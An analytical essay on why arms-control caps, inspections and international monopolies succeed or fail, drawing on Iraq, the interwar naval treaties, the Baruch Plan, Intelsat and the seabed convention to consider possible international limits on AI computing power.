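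The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* adds that, without a deal, B refuses inspectors to protect its position in a fight, even though everybody knows it is arming. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence that a state has forbidden weapons, and the United States made the mistake of treating it as good evidence in Iraq.

### Iraq after the Gulf War

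By 1996, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States invaded anyway in 2003, largely to end those programmes. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that both countries would have been better off with a deal in which Iraq disarmed, proved it and was left alone.

The United States couldn't rely on its own intelligence. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, and the truth emerged only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. So inspectors had to go nearly everywhere, including Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. They also needed access to the Special Security Office, which both concealed the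 weapons programmes and guarded Saddam.

The United States was meanwhile helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime, and almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites that bore on the regime's security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

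Fear that Iraq was cheating contributed to a war even though Iraq had stopped. The case also casts doubt on the idea that a neutral third party could avoid the trade-off by inspecting a state and reporting only whether it is complying. The United Nations inspectors were supposed to be neutral, but the CIA still infiltrated the inspections. However, Iraq was not a great power, and it faced an inspecting state that openly wanted its government gone. Few leading powers would be in that position under a cap.

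### The great powers between the wars

The interwar negotiations are better evidence on powerful states, because those states were discussing limits on themselves. They agreed to limit large warships but failed to agree on armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what each government could see for itself.

A battleship took years to build and stood in the open throughout. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that inspection was unnecessary for the number of ships or the size of their guns, since "there can be no real doubt as to the facts". Limits on armies and air forces were harder to verify, because a country with conscription had a large reserve of trained men, and factories that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers.

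Inspection could have dealt with the fear of cheating. Allied officials had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and both the British and the French thought this had worked. But Britain would not accept inspection of its own forces, because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing "the bareness of the cupboard". American officials similarly worried that Japanese inspectors would see how weak the defences of the Philippines were.

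The British wrote much of this in private cabinet papers, where they had less reason to invent excuses, so it is fairly strong evidence that the trade-off mattered. But it doesn't quite match Coe and Vaynman's model, which has only two players and no allies. In these papers, Britain worried less about an enemy attack than about France losing faith in the British promise to defend it against Germany. If anything, this suggests that states have more reasons to refuse inspectors than the theory includes.

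### The superpowers

A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would let the Soviet Union conceal less but would also make the United States reveal more. For most of the Cold War, the two sides therefore limited only what they could count from outside, such as missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could photograph.

Intermediate-range missiles were harder to monitor because they were smaller and sat on launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. Moscow refused. American policymakers then worked out what Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes, and concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either.

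In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor to detect any banned missiles leaving it without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

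Coe and Vaynman say that the trade-off had gone from severe to mild. That is plausible on the American side, where the procedures had changed. On the Soviet side, it was mostly the leaders' opinion of their own generals that had changed, and the new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also wanted agreements for other reasons. If the severity of the trade-off depends on what leaders believe, the theory is easier to apply to past negotiations than to future ones.

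Coe and Vaynman also point out that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows how important the settings were, but the share of spending that better inspection methods would have prevented could be far smaller.

### Military uses that look civilian

The trade-off is more severe for some weapons and states than for others. To check a ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs, inspectors would visit a few large plants. If states could produce the material freely but not make weapons from it, inspectors might have to search many military bases for a small activity that looks like ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors would also learn far less new information in a country with a free press and privately owned factories than in one where the army runs the factories and the government hides its economic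 troubles.

Vaynman and Volpe sort 24 military technologies by their two measures: how easy it is to tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how widely it is used. Some of the technologies changed over time, so there are 29 cases.

| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | What usually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, narrow use | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites | Agreements with few problems of monitoring |
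| Hard to tell apart, narrow use | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, often with intrusive inspection |
| Easy to tell apart, wide use | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Some agreements, with limited inspection or none |
| Hard to tell apart, wide use | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, space technology after 1970 | Almost no agreements |

Space technology moved from the best category to the worst. In the 1960s, American intelligence could easily tell a Soviet scientific satellite from a weapon. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and businesses were starting to depend on satellites. The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89 and failed each time. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle included in the ban, and the United States couldn't find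 a way to prove that it was harmless.

The Reagan administration's 1984 report to Congress called a comprehensive ban impossible to verify. The report is weak evidence by itself, because a government that simply wants a weapon can always blame verification. The evidence from the Carter administration is more convincing, because President Carter had officially adopted the aim of a verifiable ban and his officials still concluded in private that verification would be extremely difficult.

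Nuclear inspections could benefit the country being inspected. West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also thought Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that they weren't building a bomb. A state that already had the bomb might weigh the risks and benefits of inspection differently.

The two studies disagree about why the superpowers failed to agree on a ballistic missile freeze in 1964 but limited the same kind of missile in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that military missiles became easier to tell apart from space launchers, because the missiles went into silos while the launchers grew larger and kept using liquid fuel at well-known sites. A 1971 American intelligence estimate supports the second explanation, since it focused on these physical differences,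 but better satellites probably helped too. On either account, the two sides reached agreement when they no longer needed inspectors.

Vaynman and Volpe may be too pessimistic in expecting limits on military AI to fail for the same reasons as limits on drones and cyber weapons. Their data set covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but excludes components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other weapons. They describe AI as an enabling technology, so their forecast goes beyond the cases that support their theory. They also have in mind inspectors who examine algorithms and source code, whereas a cap on computing power would mostly concern chips and data centres. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they possess, but admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done, which would be too late for a state that fears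 a decisive first violation.

### Would better monitoring technology help?

Better sensors can make cheating harder and caps easier to accept, but Vaynman found in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that this depends on who controls the information. A tool helps if a state can use it from outside its rival's borders, because it then creates no new exposure. Inside those borders, it helps only if both sides can confirm what it collects and what it leaves out. A fixed camera meets this condition better than a human inspector. The host can choose where the inspector goes and for how long, but can't stop him from looking around or prove afterwards what he remembers. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included people who were there to gather intelligence.

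Many technologies make agreement harder by helping a state hide its violations, but also make it easier by helping the state hide unrelated secrets.

On this basis, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* rates small satellites as likely to make agreements easier. They are cheap, they work from outside, and a government can publish commercial images without revealing what its own spy satellites can do. Drones help when a state flies them without its rival's cooperation, but they make intrusive inspection more threatening. The article expects AI, here a tool for analysing evidence rather than the technology being capped, to make agreements less likely. AI would process information faster, but neither side could easily know what the other's algorithms might extract from the data. These forecasts date from 2021, when satellites were the only one of these tools used in arms control treaties.

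### A worked example

The numbers below are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that an arms race costs a leading state 10, and that a rival's secret breakout under a cap would cost it 100. Let *p* be the chance that a rival cheats successfully, *L* the loss if it does, *s* the value of the secrets that inspection exposes and *R* the cost of racing. The state accepts the cap if

pL + s < R

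| Arrangement | Chance of successful cheating | Loss if it succeeds | Secrets exposed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap without inspection | 20% | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Cap with revealing inspection | 5% | 100 | 8 | 13 |
| Cap with discreet inspection | 5% | 100 | 3 | 8 |
| Non-proliferation | 20% | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Without inspection, a state under a cap expects to lose 20 from a rival's cheating, twice the 10 it would lose by racing, so it refuses the cap. Inspection cuts the risk by three quarters, which lowers the expected loss to 5. If inspection also exposes secrets worth 8, the total loss is 13 and the state still refuses. If the secrets are worth only 3, the total is 8 and it accepts. Under non-proliferation, the cheater is an excluded state, and the leader loses only 5 if it succeeds, so the expected loss is 1.

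These results are sensitive to the numbers. If racing cost 15, the state would accept even the revealing inspection, and at 25 it would accept a cap with no inspectors at all. If a rival's breakout cost 300, a 5 per cent risk of it would come to 15, and the state would reject a cap whose inspections left that risk, however discreet they were. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how bad a government thinks the worst case would be. A government that puts survival above everything else may refuse a 5 per cent chance of defeat whatever the cap would save it, and comparing expected costs would then be the wrong way to model its decision.

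The expected loss under non-proliferation is low almost entirely because the excluded state is assumed to be weak. Even if a weak state were certain to succeed, the leader would lose only 5. But if the excluded state were a near-equal and the leader would lose 60 from its success, the expected loss would be 12.

The comparison also makes non-proliferation look better than it is, because it leaves out the race between members of the club, which non-proliferation doesn't end. If the leader keeps racing against its main rival, it also bears the race's loss of 10, for a total of 11. Under the cap with discreet inspection, its loss is 8, or 9 if the cap carries the same small risk from outsiders. Non-proliferation is still easy to accept, since the leader was already racing. But the example gives no reason to think it is the better arrangement, and a leader might choose it only because it can't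 get discreet inspection.

A cap also needs the rival's consent, and the rival weighs the terms for itself. A secretive government may consider the same inspection much more harmful, so terms that mean a loss of 8 for one side may mean a loss of 20 for the other.

### When imperfect detection is good enough

The case against caps is weaker when violations take a long time to matter. In the example, the leader always loses 100 when a rival cheats successfully, but in practice the loss depends on how far the rival gets before someone notices. If the leader could still respond after a late discovery and lost only 40, the expected loss under a cap without inspection would be 8, and the leader would accept the cap.

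States have made agreements knowing that monitoring would be imperfect. The interwar navies knew that espionage would miss small breaches of the tonnage limits, but this didn't worry them much because they would see a breach large enough to matter years before the ship was ready. The American negotiators of the INF Treaty understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations. In the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, inspectors monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this omission on the grounds that access to the bases could have given the United States a list of targets, so Iran might have refused the whole deal. They argue that imperfect monitoring can be enough to support an agreement.

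How much monitoring a limit needs also depends on how high it is. A cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden bombs matter much less between states that already have a hundred than between states that have none.

For AI, the answer may depend on what a cap would limit. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that if the leader's advantage keeps growing, others will need longer to break out, and weaker monitoring might be enough. But they also wrote in 2024 that rivals could often reproduce an AI achievement within months. Cyber weapons are particularly hard to cap, because almost all their value comes from secrecy, and letting inspectors count them largely reveals them. A cap that a rival could break only by building huge new data centres would be somewhat like the naval treaties, since construction is slow and visible. If the rival could break it with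 computers it already owned for civilian purposes, the better comparison would be the aircraft factories of the 1930s.

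## Why do powerful states fear capture of an international monopoly?

An international monopoly would close the gap that civilian computers leave in a cap, because no state could own the dangerous kind of equipment for any purpose. But somebody has to run the international body, and a state or bloc could capture it, which means gaining control of it and using it to its own advantage. A state that has given up its own programme has little to fall back on if a rival does this.

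Capture need not look like a coup. It can work through ordinary features of the body's design:

- Voting rules determine who can outvote whom. Majority rule lets the biggest bloc set policy, while a veto lets its holder block action against itself.
- Experts do the daily work, and if most of them come from one country, that country may gain knowledge and influence that no vote would show.
- A state that pays most of the budget can threaten to stop paying.
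- The body's plants have to stand on somebody's territory, and the host can seize them if the arrangement collapses.
- During the transition, the leading state hands over its technology in steps. If the process stops halfway, it may still have its weapons when the others have already revealed their secrets.

An international monopoly that looks fair today may not stay fair. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that institutions often reflect the balance of power at their creation and become more contested as that balance shifts. They also suggest that a monopoly might be unable to dominate the world by itself, much as a scientific agency without bombers or missiles could not deliver a warhead. But a state that captured the monopoly would presumably bring its own armed forces.

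### Owning the atom instead of inspecting it

The most serious attempt at an international monopoly began in January 1946, when the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee on atomic energy under Dean Acheson. A group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, drafted a plan at the committee's request. In March they finished the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which most people call *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

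The consultants started by trying to design an inspection system, but gave up mainly because of national rivalry. As long as countries did work of their own that they could easily turn to making bombs, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to start a secret programme. The consultants thought that no inspectors, however skilled, could cope with this pressure. There were also serious technical problems. Peaceful and military work used much the same plants and materials through most of the process, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. Few good scientists would want a job that consisted of auditing and looking for bad faith. An agency that only inspected would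 also fall behind the technology, and its inspectors could not look for devices based on principles they didn't know.

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would control the world's uranium and thorium, own the plants that turned them into bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. States could still do other research and run power reactors under licence, with fuel leased from the Authority. Inspection would become much simpler because, in the report's words, it was "not the motive but the operation which is illegal". A private uranium mine would break the rules even if its owner wanted only electricity. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could request access.

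Part of this rested on a plan to "denature" the leased fuel, or treat it so that nobody could make a bomb from it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is not possible, although people believed it was at the time. Without denatured fuel, the Authority would have had to run the power stations as well or go back to inspecting them closely.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* dealt most fully with the location of plants. The Authority would spread its mines, stockpiles and reactors among countries to keep a "strategic balance", so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, everybody would recognise the warning and the others could seize the plants on theirs. On staff and money, the report offered principles (international recruitment, fair contributions) and left most of the details to negotiators. It avoided the question of who could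 outvote whom.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the US position to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. On 14 June 1946 he told the Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) treats the speech as the opening of a revolutionary plan that failed.

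Baruch's most important change concerned punishment. The consultants had deliberately avoided discussing penalties and the veto, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American bomb programme. Baruch wanted set penalties for violations such as owning an atomic bomb, imposed by a simple majority vote. The permanent members of the Security Council would no longer be able to veto their own punishment, which might include an atomic attack.

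He also left mining and refining largely to private industry, under the Authority's licence or inspection. This left less for a hostile bloc to capture and gave American companies more work, but it also reintroduced some of the inspection the consultants had tried to avoid.

Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give nothing comparable in return at that stage. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could collect the information and then stop the process with little loss to itself. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected at the time that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Under the plan, Moscow would have had to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

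This problem predated Baruch's plan. The original plan also began with raw materials and left the dates for handing over American bombs and factories to later negotiation. In a passage that Soviet officials could also read, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured Americans that if the plan broke down during the transition, their country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

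### What Moscow said, publicly and privately

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of its taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees, one to exchange scientific information and one to ensure compliance, would work under the Security Council, where the veto would remain. Since only the United States had atomic bombs, it would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

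Soviet objections to the American plan touched on almost every route to capture. The most direct objection was that the Soviet Union could be outvoted. Gromyko told the Security Council in March 1947 that the majority in the control body might make one-sided decisions, and that his country could not count on that majority's goodwill or leave the fate of the Soviet economy in its hands. He had reason to worry, since Poland was the Soviet Union's only ally among the Commission's twelve members. Moscow had also insisted that the Commission report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, rather than to the General Assembly, where it would be outvoted.

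Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought that any controlling organisation would "in reality" probably be American. He doesn't seem to have been looking for an excuse to refuse. In October 1946 he urged the Soviet leadership to be more active in the negotiations, because it appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification.

Inspections involved an acute trade-off between transparency and security. A survey of Soviet mines and laboratories would also have shown the United States where to strike, and several American generals and commentators did argue for a preventive attack in these years. *Pravda* questioned why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the transition.

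Private cables discussed in the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center) support at least part of the public case. On 7 November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported to Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control. He suggested permanent control with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later. Moscow was therefore prepared, at least on paper, to accept inspectors from an institution in which it held a veto, roughly as one would expect if it feared capture.

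But Holloway also warns that the cables don't show that either man thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945 and wanted to deny the United States any political advantage from its monopoly. Proposing a reasonable-sounding alternative helped him do that, whether or not he would have honoured it.

### What Washington feared

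Friendly states held the majority in 1946, so the United States was in little danger of being outvoted. It feared instead that the Soviet Union would cheat and then veto any response. This isn't quite capture, since the violator would not control the Authority, but the Americans would be in much the same position because they would have given up their bombs for protection they could not use.

American officials also had military reasons to hesitate to give up the bomb. American forces had shrunk after World War II and could not have defended Europe against a Soviet invasion, so many officials considered the bomb essential. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the United States could give it up only after an enforceable ban on war, which he did not expect.

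Sharing knowledge was a risk even if the plan went well. The consultants estimated that American theoretical secrets might save a rival a year or so, or perhaps no significant time at all. That may have been about right for the theory, but Washington also wanted to hide how few bombs it had (fewer than 20 even in 1947) and its secret attempt to buy up the world's best uranium. Practical help would also have been very useful to Soviet engineers, who were struggling in 1946 with their first experimental reactor. The exposure of a Soviet spy ring early that year probably made an internationally recruited staff less attractive.

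Many officials were also confident that the American monopoly would last. They thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the necessary industry, and some counted on a far more powerful hydrogen bomb to keep the United States ahead. A government that expects to lead for a decade or more has little reason to make concessions for an agreement now.

The quarrel over the veto was partly misguided. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, the others could respond however they liked, including by war, and no UN vote would prevent it. Abolishing the veto would not make punishment certain either. But by then Baruch had told the American public so often that the veto was crucial that he had little room to compromise. The critics were right about how states could respond to a violation, but voting rules would still have mattered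 for the Authority's ordinary decisions, such as where to put reactors and who got fuel.

On those decisions, no voting threshold could have reassured both sides. Suppose the Commission's line-up carried over to the Authority, with ten members on the American side and two on the Soviet side, and that a decision needs *q* of the twelve votes. If

q ≤ 10

the American side can decide everything alone. If

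q ≥ 11

the Soviet side can block everything. Every possible rule gives one side a reason to fear either capture or paralysis. A compromise would have required members who voted sometimes with one side and sometimes with the other, and in late 1946 there were hardly any.

### The vote, and when the veto came

The Soviet Union did not veto the Baruch Plan in December 1946, though many accounts say it did. On 30 December the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, while the Wilson Center account places it in the Commission. The Wilson Center account is right, because twelve countries voted or abstained and the Council had only eleven members at the time. The Commission consisted of those eleven countries and Canada.

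The abstentions in the Commission served as a warning. They could not legally block the plan, but everybody understood that it needed the Security Council's approval and that Moscow could veto it there. The Council asked for a second report in March 1947, and the talks dragged on.

The Soviet Union did not veto the plan until eighteen months after the 1946 vote. United Nations meeting records show that on 22 June 1948 the United States asked the Security Council to approve the Commission's main findings, by then a more developed version of the 1946 plan. Nine members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Soviet Ukraine voted against. Because the Soviet Union was a permanent member, its vote alone defeated the resolution. In November the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, approved the same plan by 40 votes to 6. This must have confirmed Moscow's fear that it would be outvoted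 under majority rule.

### Could any version have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure of international control was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. In their view, clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have prevented it. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival, and any sequence of steps favoured one side. Support was weak in both capitals, and by mid-1946 the American administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

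Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine international control of nuclear weapons succeeding only in a very different world. Stalin might have died in the autumn of 1945 and left successors who were content with second place, as one historian has speculated. The United States and the Soviet Union might have had equal conventional and nuclear forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. Their leaders might have feared an arms race far more. Zaidi and Dafoe also list a successful American strike on the Soviet nuclear programme, although that would not really be international control.

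Others, including Wallace in 1946, have put more of the blame on the American offer. The historian Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, suggests that Baruch may have designed the plan as obvious propaganda. If he did, its rejection is weak evidence of how Moscow would have received a sincere proposal. Barton Bernstein, writing in 1974, divided the blame more evenly, concluding that neither government would take the risks the other required.

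The pessimists seem to have the better case, at least while Stalin was alive. The original plan would have avoided the argument about the veto, but it still asked the Soviet Union to open its mines while American factories kept running. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. This is a late recollection by an interested party, but it fits the Soviet crash programme. The main weakness in the pessimists' case is that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, which Zaidi and Dafoe admit.

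If Stalin would have refused even an Authority that he trusted, his diplomats' complaints about a Western majority, even if sincere, can't have been the decisive reason for the refusal. On the American side, Zaidi and Dafoe attribute Baruch's separate plan partly to his ego, so security concerns probably don't explain every clause of it. The 1946 negotiations therefore show that both sides worried about who would control the institution, but not that different control arrangements would have persuaded them to accept it.

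### Intelsat, or a monopoly with a majority shareholder

Civilian bodies are a cleaner test of whether control matters, because some of them changed their rules over time. Intelsat, the international organisation for satellite communications, began in August 1964 with a plan for a single global system. Its interim agreement tied each member's votes to its share of the investment. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created to represent the United States, started with 61 per cent. On important questions, a proposal needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, or 73.5 per cent at the start. Comsat could therefore block anything, and it could pass most things with a few partners. The agreement also limited how far new members could dilute the founders' shares, so that Comsat would always keep just over half. Comsat also managed the system, and American firms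 won most of the early contracts.

The United States warmly supported Intelsat's international monopoly and defended it even against American allies. When France and West Germany needed American rockets to launch their Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, the United States agreed only if the satellites did not compete commercially with Intelsat.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat. Voting shares depended on expected international traffic, and it had little, so its vote would have been tiny. In 1968 it proposed a rival body, Intersputnik, and in 1971 it signed the founding agreement with eight allies. Intersputnik's voting rules were much more equal than Intelsat's, with one vote for each member, but the Soviet Union owned the satellites and so didn't need many votes to keep control.

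The capture explanation fits the leader's support for a monopoly that it controlled and its rival's refusal to join, but it fits less well with the leader's decision to stay after losing its majority. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, stopped any member from casting more than 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board, gave every member state one vote in an assembly, and moved management from Comsat to an international staff over the following years. The United States had pressed for better terms, but it accepted these and stayed. It lost little besides its majority, since it still had the most advanced satellite industry and the largest single share. In 1984, when the US share was much smaller, the Reagan administration decided to allow private competitors, though this may have had more to do with its enthusiasm for free markets than with voting power.

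A powerful state will evidently accept less control when the worst outcome is high prices for telephone calls. The Soviet refusal to join Intelsat is harder to apply to weapons. Intelsat was no less useful to its members because Intersputnik existed, but a second authority with atomic bombs would have defeated the purpose of the first.

### The seabed, where the leader could be outvoted

The United States began in charge of Intelsat, but the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea would have given it a much weaker position in seabed mining. The convention created an International Seabed Authority to control mining in the deep ocean beyond national waters, where companies hoped to collect lumps of metal ore from the sea floor. The Authority would also have its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private firm that wanted to mine would have to survey two sites and let the Authority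 reserve one of them for the Enterprise or for developing countries.

President Reagan announced in January 1982 that he wanted major changes, including a say for the United States that reflected its interests and financial contribution. He didn't get enough of them, and the United States voted against the convention when the conference adopted it that April by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. In July Reagan said he would not sign it.

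The United States worried that poorer countries, which formed a large majority, would run the Authority and use American money and technology to build a competitor to American firms. No rival great power was going to take it over. The Soviet Union abstained in April, although it signed the convention later that year. The case is evidence of a broader fear than the one Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, that a leading state will be permanently outvoted, whoever is in the majority.

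An agreement reached in July 1994 changed the mining rules on almost exactly the points Reagan had complained about.

| Issue | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the 36-member Council | Different majorities, or consensus, according to the subject | Usually two-thirds, but a majority in any one group of interested states can block |
| Guaranteed seat | The largest consumer of the minerals | The state with the largest economy when the convention took effect |
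| The Enterprise | Members had to help fund its first mine | It must begin with joint ventures, and members need not fund a mine |
| Mining technology | Firms had to offer theirs to the Enterprise on commercial terms | No compulsory transfer |
| Later changes to the mining system | Three-quarters of members could eventually bind the rest | Amendments need consensus in the Council |

The change in voting avoids the problem of 1946 by dividing the members differently. Countries that consume the metals, countries that invest in mining and countries that export the same metals from mines on land each have enough votes in their own group to protect themselves, so the agreement in effect gives out several vetoes. That works tolerably well for mining, because blocking a licence leaves the ore in place. With a weapons monopoly, the Council might have to act against a member that was months from a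 bomb, and the same vetoes could keep it from acting in time.

Germany, Britain, Japan and most other industrial countries joined after the terms changed, which suggests that control had been a real objection rather than a pretext. But by 1994 metal prices had fallen, commercial mining looked decades away, and governments had become friendlier to private business, so all sides had less to lose from a compromise.

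The United States signed the 1994 agreement too, but the Senate has never approved the convention. Some senators who opposed it still objected to the Authority's power over American companies, even though the new terms gave the United States a guaranteed seat and considerable power to block decisions. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law, including for areas beyond national waters.

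The United States refused a seat on a body governing seabed ore that nobody was yet mining commercially, so it would probably demand much tighter control over a monopoly that held its most powerful weapons. But the seabed case may exaggerate how stubborn a leading state would be. The United States lost very little by refusing to join, whereas refusing a weapons monopoly could lead to an arms race. A government that feared an arms race enough might accept voting rules that it would never accept for mining, although neither superpower feared one enough in 1946.

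## Have great powers ever accepted caps on themselves?

Great powers have signed dozens of treaties that limit their own weapons. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find "no clear example" of great powers agreeing to limit the development of a powerful weapon unless they had a substitute for it. A substitute is another weapon that does the same military job, which makes the first one easy to give up. Their finding covers only the development of powerful weapons, so it isn't contradicted by limits on how many weapons a state may have or by bans on weapons that nobody much wanted.

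They discuss three treaties in about a page and list the others in an appendix. The table below applies the same five questions to a larger set of treaties. "The five" are the United States, Russia (or the Soviet Union before it), Britain, France and China.

| Treaty | Whom it bound | What it limited | Possible substitute | Verification | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declarations, 1899 | Most great powers, though Britain and the United States rejected some | Use of bombs from balloons, gas shells and expanding bullets | Ordinary shells and bullets | None | Balloon ban lapsed after five years, gas warfare began in 1915 |
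| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | Number, size and guns of battleships | Cruisers and submarines, in part | No inspectors | Japan gave notice in 1934, expired in 1936 |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | The five | Deployment of nuclear weapons in space | Long-range missiles | Observation from Earth, visits to bases on the Moon | Still in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The five | Development, production and possession | Nuclear weapons | None | Still in force, but the Soviet Union broke it |
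| SALT I (1972) and SALT II (1979) | United States, Soviet Union | Number of missile launchers, and in SALT II new types of missile | More warheads on each missile | Satellites and other national means | SALT I lapsed in 1977, SALT II never entered into force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Deployment of missile defences, and development of some kinds | The threat of retaliation | Satellites and other national means | United States left in 2002 |
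| INF Treaty, 1987 | United States, Soviet Union | Production, flight tests and possession of medium-range land-based missiles | Missiles on ships and aircraft | National means and inspections | United States left in 2019 |
| START I (1991) and New START (2010) | United States, Soviet Union, then Russia | Mainly the number of deployed warheads, missiles and bombers | Other nuclear forces | National means and inspections | Expired in 2009 and 2026 |
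| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | The five | Development, production, possession and use | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Declarations and inspections | Still in force |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | The five signed, but the United States and China never ratified | Nuclear explosions, and so one stage of development | Computer simulation and old test data | Worldwide sensors, with inspections once in force | Never entered into force |

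Several of these cases are consistent with the claim. Russia called the Hague conference of 1899 and proposed to freeze the size of armies for five years, partly because Austria-Hungary was about to buy quick-firing field guns that Russia could hardly afford to match. Germany rejected the freeze. The delegates did agree to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, which were useless as bombers at the time. When they met again in 1907, aircraft had begun to fly, and Germany, France, Russia and Japan refused to renew the ban.

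The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans stationing nuclear weapons in orbit but not firing missiles through space, which was already a better way to deliver them. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced SALT I, which froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so the United States and the Soviet Union added warheads. The START treaties limited warheads too. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the START limits to diminishing returns, since a state that is sure it can retaliate after an attack gains little from one more warhead.

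SALT II went further and would have limited development by allowing each side only one new type of long-range missile. But the US Senate never approved the treaty, and *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) reports that the Soviet Union broke it by developing the SS-25 missile and encrypting test data.

Battleships, missile defence, chemical weapons and nuclear tests are harder to explain away.

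### Battleships

In 1922 great powers measured one another's strength by their battleships. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also stopped most new construction for ten years, and no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty restricted how good a battleship could be as well as how many a country had. The size limit made a difference, because once Japan was free of the treaty it began the *Yamato*, with 18-inch guns and nearly twice the permitted tonnage.

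Emery-Xu and colleagues list the Washington treaty but don't discuss it. They could reply that states accepted its cap on battleships because they had substitutes, and navies did build many cruisers of the largest size still allowed. But a cruiser couldn't fight a battleship, and few admirals in 1922 thought submarines or aircraft had replaced the battleship. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan also limited cruisers and submarines, which is hard to explain if they had accepted the first cap because they could still build as many of those ships as they wanted.

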